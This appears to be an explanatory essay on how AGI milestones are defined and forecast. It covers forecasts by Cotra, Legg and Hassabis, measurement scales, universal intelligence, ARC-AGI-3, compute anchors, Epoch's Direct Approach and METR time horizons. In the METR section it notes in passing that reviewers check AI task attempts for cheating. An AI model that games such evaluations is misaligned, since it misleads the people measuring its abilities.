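For AI research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. These forecasts of roughly two, four and five years support her warning that changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast. She adds that AIs might already have reached adequacy without anyone noticing, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

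Cotra's main proposal in January was a different kind of milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. In such a population, the AIs and their machines could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra thought this milestone might be reached within five years and more likely than not within ten.

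The clairvoyant would again have to know about a hypothetical world, but would have few questions about what the words mean. Cotra concedes there will probably be an ambiguous period when a few humans still do odd jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

The milestone reveals real disagreement. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. Cotra again said it was more likely than not within 10 years. A few unusual jobs in the supply chain are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

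Cotra has also found that a simple-looking prediction can be hard to judge, even for the person who made it. She had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would probably not be able to write, from scratch, a paper that "could get published" in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By the summer, AI was proving dozens of theorems, and she decided that the prediction had failed. In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she admits that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

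### Two standards from DeepMind

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company that became Google DeepMind, use different thresholds for AGI. Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

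Legg proposes to judge minimal AGI with a broad set of typical tasks. If a system passes them all, teams of people with full access to it spend months searching for weak points. The system qualifies if they find none. This suits AI's uneven abilities much better than a fixed exam. The clairvoyant would still need to know who is on the teams, how long they have and whether one strange failure is enough to disqualify a system. A more skilful team would also find weak points that others miss, which would make the date later.

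In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The date is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" left about 15 months if it means before 2028 begins and about 27 if it includes the whole year.

Hassabis requires all human cognitive capabilities from the start. In a Wall Street Journal profile from October 2026, which also ran as Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected such a system within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Legg's full AGI is nearly the same target, but adding his gap of three to six years to 2028 gives 2031 to 2034. Either the two men disagree about the technology or Legg's gap, which he gave in an earlier interview,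 is out of date.

Hassabis's forecast has also changed quickly. In January he said AGI was five to ten years away, as Marcus (2026) recalls in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, and he then also required "physical intelligence" like that of elite athletes. The October profile describes the target only as the full cognitive range of the brain. If he has dropped the physical requirement, part of the change in his date comes from an easier definition. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, shares the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

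Hassabis also suggests an "Einstein test", which two reports describe differently. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives a cut-off of 1901 and the discoveries of 1905 as the goal. An AI with the 1911 cut-off would start with one of general relativity's main ideas, because Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

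Once one version of the test is fixed, the clairvoyant would only need to ask how much prompting the experimenters may give. But the test matches Hassabis's own definition poorly, because it covers one great achievement in physics and leaves out everything else he wants AGI to do.

### Which stage the date refers to

Of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish (capability, deployment and social change), most of the definitions above concern capability, but one depends on deployment:

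| Milestone | Stage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak | Capability, once public | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, strong | Capability, once public | Median November 2030 |
| Automated Coder | Capability, perhaps still secret | About May 2028 (Kokotajlo's estimates, August 2026) |
| Minimal AGI | Capability | 50% by 2028 (Legg, September 2026) |
| AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Capability | Late 2028 to late 2029 (Hassabis, October 2026) |
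| Self-sufficient AI | Deployment | More likely than not by early 2036 (Cotra, January 2026) |

The Automated Coder date is probably later than the one Kokotajlo would give now. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that by November, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had AI rapidly speeding up its own improvement (an intelligence explosion) in 2027.

Later stages are generally easier to judge because economists can look for social change in statistics on output and jobs. A new capability is harder to judge because it may exist only inside one company, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can fully establish the broad, real-world abilities that matter most. This matters for safety because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone deploys it widely.

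The length of the gap between stages is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own supply chains within a couple of years of being able to, so she is happy to use a milestone that depends on deployment. Someone who expects a longer delay could agree with her about the technology and still give a much later date.

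Some policymakers would prefer a threshold on training computation, which regulators can observe more easily than ability. Sarma and colleagues consider such a threshold crude, because the same amount of computation can produce systems of very different ability and developers can stay just below the threshold.

### Conditions outside the wording

A milestone with clear criteria can still depend on unstated conditions, such as cost. Cotra notes that her predictions about what AI can do need a spending limit, strictly speaking. Where it matters, she assumes a limit of roughly what a human would charge for the same task.

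A bigger condition is that governments do not slow development down, which the AI Futures Project now assumes when it gives dates. Metaculus attaches no such condition, so its medians include whatever chance of regulation, war or recession its users see, and the two sets of dates are not directly comparable.

Converting one kind of date into the other takes more than a guess at the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can reach some milestone by 2030 if nobody interferes. Suppose also that governments would step in, and delay it past 2030, in 60% of the cases where progress is that fast, but never where it is slow. Out of 100 possible futures:

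| | Governments step in | Nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30 futures, milestone delayed | 20 futures, milestone by 2030 |
| Slow progress | 0 futures | 50 futures, no milestone by 2030 |

The forecast is a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", but it actually arrives by then in only 20 of the 100 futures. All 20 are among the 70 futures without government interference, where the rate is still only 29% because many of the fast cases are among the 30 in which governments interfered. If judges scored only the 70, a forecaster whose 50% was exactly right would look overconfident. To score the other 30, the clairvoyant would have to work out how fast AI would have developed without interference.

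## Treating intelligence as a quantity

A forecaster can use resolution criteria to decide whether a milestone has happened, but also needs to know how far away it is. That requires a measure of capability, and the type of scale it uses determines what the forecaster can do with the numbers.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale shows only the order of things. In a race, the runner who came second may have beaten the runner who came third by a minute or by an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so ratios depend on the unit. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios stay the same when the unit changes. A plank that is twice as long as another in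 centimetres is also twice as long in inches.

"Twice as intelligent" makes sense only on a ratio scale, and IQ is not one. Test makers rank people against others of their age, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 140 ranks far above someone with an IQ of 70, but the scores do not mean that the first person has twice as much intelligence.

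A straight-line trend needs at least an interval scale, because "straight" means equal gains in equal times. Suppose a benchmark puts AI models in the right order but its scores mean nothing beyond that. Any relabelling that keeps the order is then just as good. Here the "stretched" score is the original squared and divided by ten, and the "squashed" score is its square root:

| | Original | Stretched | Squashed |
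|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2023 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Best model of 2024 | 20 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Best model of 2025 | 30 | 90 | 5.5 |
| Best model of 2026 | 40 | 160 | 6.3 |
| Human expert | 80 | 640 | 8.9 |
| Expert level reached, if the last year's gain repeats every year | 2030 | about 2033 | about 2029 |

The same models show steady progress in the original scores, accelerating progress in the stretched scores and slowing progress in the squashed scores. A forecaster who extended the accelerating curve would still get 2030. The date therefore changes when the forecaster assumes a simple trend, such as a straight line, on one particular scale, and not because of the relabelling itself. A long run of straight-line progress on a benchmark is some reason to expect more of it there, but it does not show that intelligence is growing steadily.

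### A formula nobody can compute

The most ambitious attempt at a true quantity comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The agent's score is a weighted sum over all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1:

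Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can do only one fairly complicated thing. A simple program that records which actions led to rewards would score higher.

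In theory, this is a ratio scale. Zero means no reward anywhere, and doubling the score means doubling the weighted reward. But nobody can calculate the score, because to be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes a practical test hard to build.

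The score also depends on a reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines lengthens any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. A few extra bits barely change the length of a long program, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

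Suppose agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in environment X and 0.1 in environment Y, and agent B has the reverse. If describing X takes 5 bits on one machine and describing Y takes 8, the two environments add 0.0285 to A's score and 0.0066 to B's. On a machine where X takes 8 bits and Y takes 5, these amounts are swapped. Judged on these environments alone, A is about four times as intelligent as B on the first machine and about a quarter as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

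Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests reward the same preference when the correct answer for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Anyone who agrees needs another way to weight environments, because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight.

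This work gives forecasters a definition but no data. It contains no scores for current AI systems or for humans, so forecasters have no trend to extend and no threshold to extend it to.

### Learning efficiency

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data.

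The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 applies the idea to game-like puzzles without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few actions. In April 2026 the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

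Actions are countable and have a true zero, so "half as many actions as a person" is a meaningful ratio. But it only compares actions in puzzles, and it leaves out what the model learned before the test, which Chollet's definition would take into account.

The score also depends on the software that connects the model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attributes the higher score of 99.9% to an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with humans, who remember their own reasoning between moves, while 62.7% is fairer for comparing it with rival models.

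Unlike universal intelligence, this measure has data and a human reference point. But scores rose from near zero to nearly 100% in about five months, so forecasters had little trend to fit, and a model at 99.9% has almost no room to improve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not regard a top score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out most of the real world's complexity.

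### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different tests go together. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points:

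| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This gives a forecaster a trend and a threshold. A straight line through the two totals, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025, reaches 100 in about January 2029. But if the three memory domains counted double, the same method would give mid-2030. Extending each domain's score separately would give no date, because three of the scores did not improve between the two models.

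Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the same danger and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The profile still depends on a test measuring the same ability in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats whether it does as an open question, one we cannot settle from the long record of testing people. Repeating a list of digits strains a person's memory, for example, while a language model can have the whole list in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that when developers use very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory, a system can look more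 general than it is.

The two totals are also out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had appeared since. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and a forecaster would learn more from a third score than from any adjustment of the weights.

### Superintelligence measured in people

In the AI Futures Project's model, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Comparing two gaps requires only an interval scale, so the definition does not depend on measuring a total amount of intelligence from a true zero.

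The interval scale comes from percentiles. The modellers imagine drawing endless people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and ask what fraction p of them the AI would outperform. The inverse of the bell curve, written Φ⁻¹, converts that fraction into a number of standard deviations above the median:

s = Φ⁻¹(p)

s_AI − s_best = 2 × (s_best − s_median)

If the best human is one in a thousand, s_best is about 3.1 and s_median is 0, so the AI has to reach 9.3. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ would be that far above the median, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The scale therefore describes real people up to about 3, above which it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

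The target also depends on the size of the comparison group. If the best human is one in a million, s_best is 4.75 and the AI needs to reach about 14. To stop small professions having easier targets than large ones, the modellers define the "median professional" as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, if all of them had trained for the job. This makes the standard more uniform, but nobody can test it directly because that workforce is hypothetical.

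Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* works through an example in which the choice of scale makes a large difference. An AI starts as roughly the 100th best researcher in a field and then gains a millionfold in effective compute. If every tenfold gain improves its rank 20-fold, it ends up matching the best person from a million Earths. If every tenfold gain instead adds 1.2 standard deviations, it ends up about 6 standard deviations above the best human. In a profession of two million people, where the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, the first assumption puts the AI about 7 standard deviations above the median and the second puts it about 11 above.

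Both versions start from the same ranking of people. Redwood Research thinks ranks may work better near the top of the human range and standard deviations may work better beyond it, because the best possible Go program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The figure of 1.2 comes partly from exam results, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5. According to the post, the figure has "huge error bars".

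### How much better a researcher can be

The AI Futures Project's model uses standard deviations to quantify research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Taste has a natural ratio scale, because one researcher's progress per experiment can be expressed as a multiple of another's. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7. In the model, taste grows exponentially between these points, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5.

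Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned the model's extension of this curve to nine standard deviations. That is three times as far as three standard deviations, so the model cubes the 3.7-fold advantage to get about 50. Kwa had no idea whether such a researcher would have ideas 50 times better. His exchange with the modellers appears under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

They replied that the model includes limits on taste, so taste grows more slowly than an exponential in practice, and that an exponential fits well around the human range. As evidence they cited their survey of 12 people, to be taken "with a huge grain of salt". From the answers they calculated how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, then divided that by the rise per standard deviation between the median and the top. A perfect exponential would give a ratio of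 1. The median ratio was 1.01 for a group of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a group of 100.

That is only weak evidence for the curve, even within the human range, because the range from the median to the top contains the range from the 90th percentile to the top, and this overlap brings the ratio closer to 1. The survey provides no evidence about nine standard deviations, so Kwa's question remains open.

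The figure of 3.7 is itself a judgement, and any error in it grows when the model extends the curve. Eli Lifland raised his estimate to 4 in August 2026, and this 8% increase raises the cube from about 50 to 64. Researchers' pay can't replace a direct measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that star researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher, but calls it "naive" to attribute the gap to sheer superiority.

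### Effective compute and the Epoch index

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Computation can be counted, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. Efficiency is harder to measure because it means how much less computation a newer training method needs to produce an equally capable model. Calculating effective compute therefore requires deciding when two models are equally capable.

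Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the computation to match an old model's score in mathematics, but half the computation to match its score in writing. Software efficiency has then risen tenfold as measured by the mathematics test, or twofold as measured by the writing test. If the old method could not reach the new model's score with any amount of computation, the efficiency gain has no finite value.

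Researchers used to compare models by how well they predicted text. METR pointed out in 2025 that this measure misses gains from later stages of training, such as those behind reasoning models, and that no single benchmark compares models faithfully. For a forecasting survey, it instead defined equal capability by how an imaginary panel of experts would judge the models' economic value. This definition is closer to what people care about, but different panels could disagree.

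In the AI Futures Project's model, the effective compute of a leading model is the computation needed to match it with present-day training methods. The model originally tied this quantity to capability through time horizons. Since August 2026 its website has by default shown the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The modellers convert one quantity into the other with a straight line:

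ECI = 161 + k × log₁₀(E ÷ E_today)

Here E is effective compute, 161 was the leading score when they set the scale, and k is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in E. They chose k so that the index rises at its present rate of 15 points a year when effective compute grows at its present rate. Redwood Research roughly estimates that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.2 powers of ten, which would make k about 12.5.

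The growth figure is consistent with Epoch AI's scores. GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June 2026, a rise of 12.5 points in ten months. Individual scores are less certain. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro was 158.95 to 164.88, a width equal to nearly five months of progress at that pace.

Like Celsius, the index has an arbitrary zero, so Claude Fable 5's higher score does not mean it is 8% more capable than GPT-5. The straight line is also a choice. Any smooth curve looks straight close to a single point, so matching today's level and growth does not show that every tenfold gain will keep adding the same number of points. The modellers find it "increasingly fraught" to treat training computation as one number that determines capability. At 15 points a year, the index would rise from 161 to 191 in two years, but the scale does not indicate what an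 AI scoring 191 could do.

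## From a proxy to a milestone

A forecaster can turn an index that climbs 15 points a year into a date only by naming a threshold, the score at which the milestone arrives. The forecaster doesn't need to define intelligence if people can measure the proxy and have some reason to believe the threshold. Forecasters have been looking for a proxy and threshold that do well on both counts since the 1980s.

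### Computation and the brain

The first proxy was computing power, with the human brain as the threshold. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, then extended the trend in computer hardware until machines could match it. His 1988 estimate was 2010, which he changed to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Shane Legg each used the method in about 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

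The speed of a computer is easy to measure, but estimates of the brain's speed differ by several powers of ten. If computers double in speed every two years, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the forecast date by about 20 years. A computer as fast as a brain would also need the right program, and the method doesn't address how anyone would get one.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took the computation needed to train such a program as the threshold. Her report used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by judgement:

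| Anchor | What sets the amount of training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, quick feedback | A brain-sized network that learns the result of its actions within minutes | 20% |
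| Neural network, medium feedback | The same, within hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, slow feedback | The same, within weeks to years | 15% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ operations in 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations.

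Cotra combined the anchors into one distribution for the computation needed to reach her milestone, transformative AI, with 2020 methods. She lowered the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and estimated the largest training run that anyone would pay for as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the distribution that that year's largest run would cover. This probability reached 50% in about 2050.

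For any single anchor, the last steps come down to a division:

years to wait = log₁₀(computation needed ÷ largest run today) ÷ (powers of ten gained per year)

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the dates they imply are 34 years apart. At the 1.2 orders of magnitude a year that Redwood Research estimates for recent progress, the gap is 14 years. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore adds less uncertainty to the forecast date when the proxy grows quickly.

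Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He compared this to energy use: a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. How much computation AGI needs depends on methods that nobody has invented yet, and a single discovery could cut the requirement by an unknown factor. He also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, as predictions about AI have traditionally been.

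Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set a rough limit on how late transformative AI was likely to arrive, not to pinpoint a date. He reasoned that if existing methods would probably succeed at a cost somebody could pay this century, a better method would only bring the date forward.

Accepting this reply means giving up the median, the number most people quoted. The remaining claim, that the milestone will probably be reached this century, has held up well because most forecasts have moved earlier since 2020, though it was always easier to get right. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the precise date than against the limit, unless present methods cannot reach the milestone at any affordable scale.

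### Automation before the milestone

Cotra's calculation leaves out AI's contribution to its own development before the milestone. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, later included it in his Full Takeoff Model, as did Epoch AI in GATE. Both models base the training requirement for AGI on the brain, as Cotra did, but they also divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all.

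A simple case shows why partial automation matters. Suppose a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and its staff can move to whatever tasks AI cannot do. If AI takes over a share f of the work at almost no cost, each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as many people. The project runs 1.25 times as fast when 20% of the work is automated, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%.

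The models feed the extra research effort into an equation for software progress in which each improvement takes more effort than the last. Software efficiency multiplied by training computation gives effective compute. As effective compute grows, it automates more tasks, and the loop starts again. Progress speeds up if the extra effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

Davidson's own settings gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The newer data moved the date about a decade earlier but did not make the threshold any more certain. GATE's median settings give 2034.

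The simple case also assumes that researchers have enough computing power for experiments. Some economists expected a shortage to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace counts against the strong form of that view, because the shortage has not prevented it. He still considers it plausible that computing power will become the limit later.

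### Writing that passes for human

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach bases its threshold on human writing. It assumes that an AI is as good at a task as a person if nobody can tell their work apart. Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers as the task because it thought automating science was the most likely way for software to transform the world. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method and tests how much its inputs matter.

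The proxy is loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. The Direct Approach uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to over 400 models:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of word pieces in its training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

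The gap L − E is also roughly the evidence that each word piece gives an ideal judge trying to identify the writer. Going from even odds to 90% certainty, or odds of 9 to 1, takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. If the gap is 0.001, the judge has to read about 2,200 word pieces. If it is 0.0001, the judge has to read about 22,000, which is more than most papers contain.

People are worse judges than this, so Epoch AI multiplies the length by a "human slowdown factor". An AI reaches the threshold when a human judge would need more text than one average paper. The formula converts that threshold into an amount of training computation, and projections of software efficiency, spending and hardware turn that amount into a date. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

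Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, although Epoch AI described an experiment that could. Convergence Analysis tried several values in the interactive version of the model:

| Setting | Median date |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own: slowdown factor of 6.6 to 433 (80% interval), one paper | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Ten times as much text | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

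Better judges make the date later because the AI has to write better to fool them. Changes that favored an earlier date had little effect. The earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model rules out any amount of computation that developers had already used.

The formula was also in doubt. When Epoch AI's researchers refitted it to data recovered from DeepMind's published graph, β rose from 0.28 to 0.37. Cutting the last term to a tenth of its size takes about 3,700 times as much data with the old value and about 500 times as much with the new one. In a separate notebook version of the model, this change moved the median from 2054 to 2044. With the original formula, the notebook's median was 21 years later than the interactive version's, probably because the two used different settings for the judge and the length of text.

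Epoch AI presented the method as a theoretical framework that gives an upper limit on the computation needed, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. The limit holds only if writing indistinguishable from a scientist's implies equal ability, and a paper is a poor record of the failed experiments behind it.

Loss has also turned out to miss much of what makes models useful. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a form of it as a shared measure for the industry and published its own figures. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues built. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of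 training, which loss doesn't measure. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so a forecaster who measured loss perfectly would still not know the threshold.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the tasks AI systems can complete rather than how well they predict text. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

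METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. Each AI then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.

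METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the AI's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The AI then has a 33% chance on a 16-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 80% on a 2-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. Its 99% horizon is just under 5 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

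An AI with an 8-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people 8 hours. AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at one third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might finish an "8-hour" task much sooner.

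The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, which surprised Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute because reliable success sounds much harder to achieve. His *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025) treats a long task as a chain of steps that must all go well. If every step has the same small risk of failure, halving that risk doubles the length of task an AI can complete at any given success rate. A more flexible version explains some patterns across models that METR's curve does not capture, but not the patterns across tasks.

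From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, which gave the same long-run doubling time of 196 days but showed much faster growth in recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, estimated that the horizon was recently growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

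Growth had not slowed by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, the same tenfold growth per year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The measurement has become harder because AIs keep exhausting the supply of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as already nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the present pace. Longer tasks would narrow it, but a person needs more than three working days to complete a 27-hour task once, and METR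 prefers to time each task several times.

METR has also added tasks without a simple right answer. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks.

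### Clean tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. The timing objection matters less than it seems to. If the testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same. A forecast with a fixed threshold would then move by one doubling, or 3.6 months. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would distort the trend.

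The complaint about realism is more serious. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and has found that AIs do worse on messier ones. The best evidence about the size of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
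| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve with the same shape as METR's, drawn through the middle of these ranges, crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. On that rough reading, the horizon for real research at OpenAI doubled every five months and is still about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The same curves cross 80% at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so the 80% horizon hardly grew, although OpenAI's figures contain no tasks that short.

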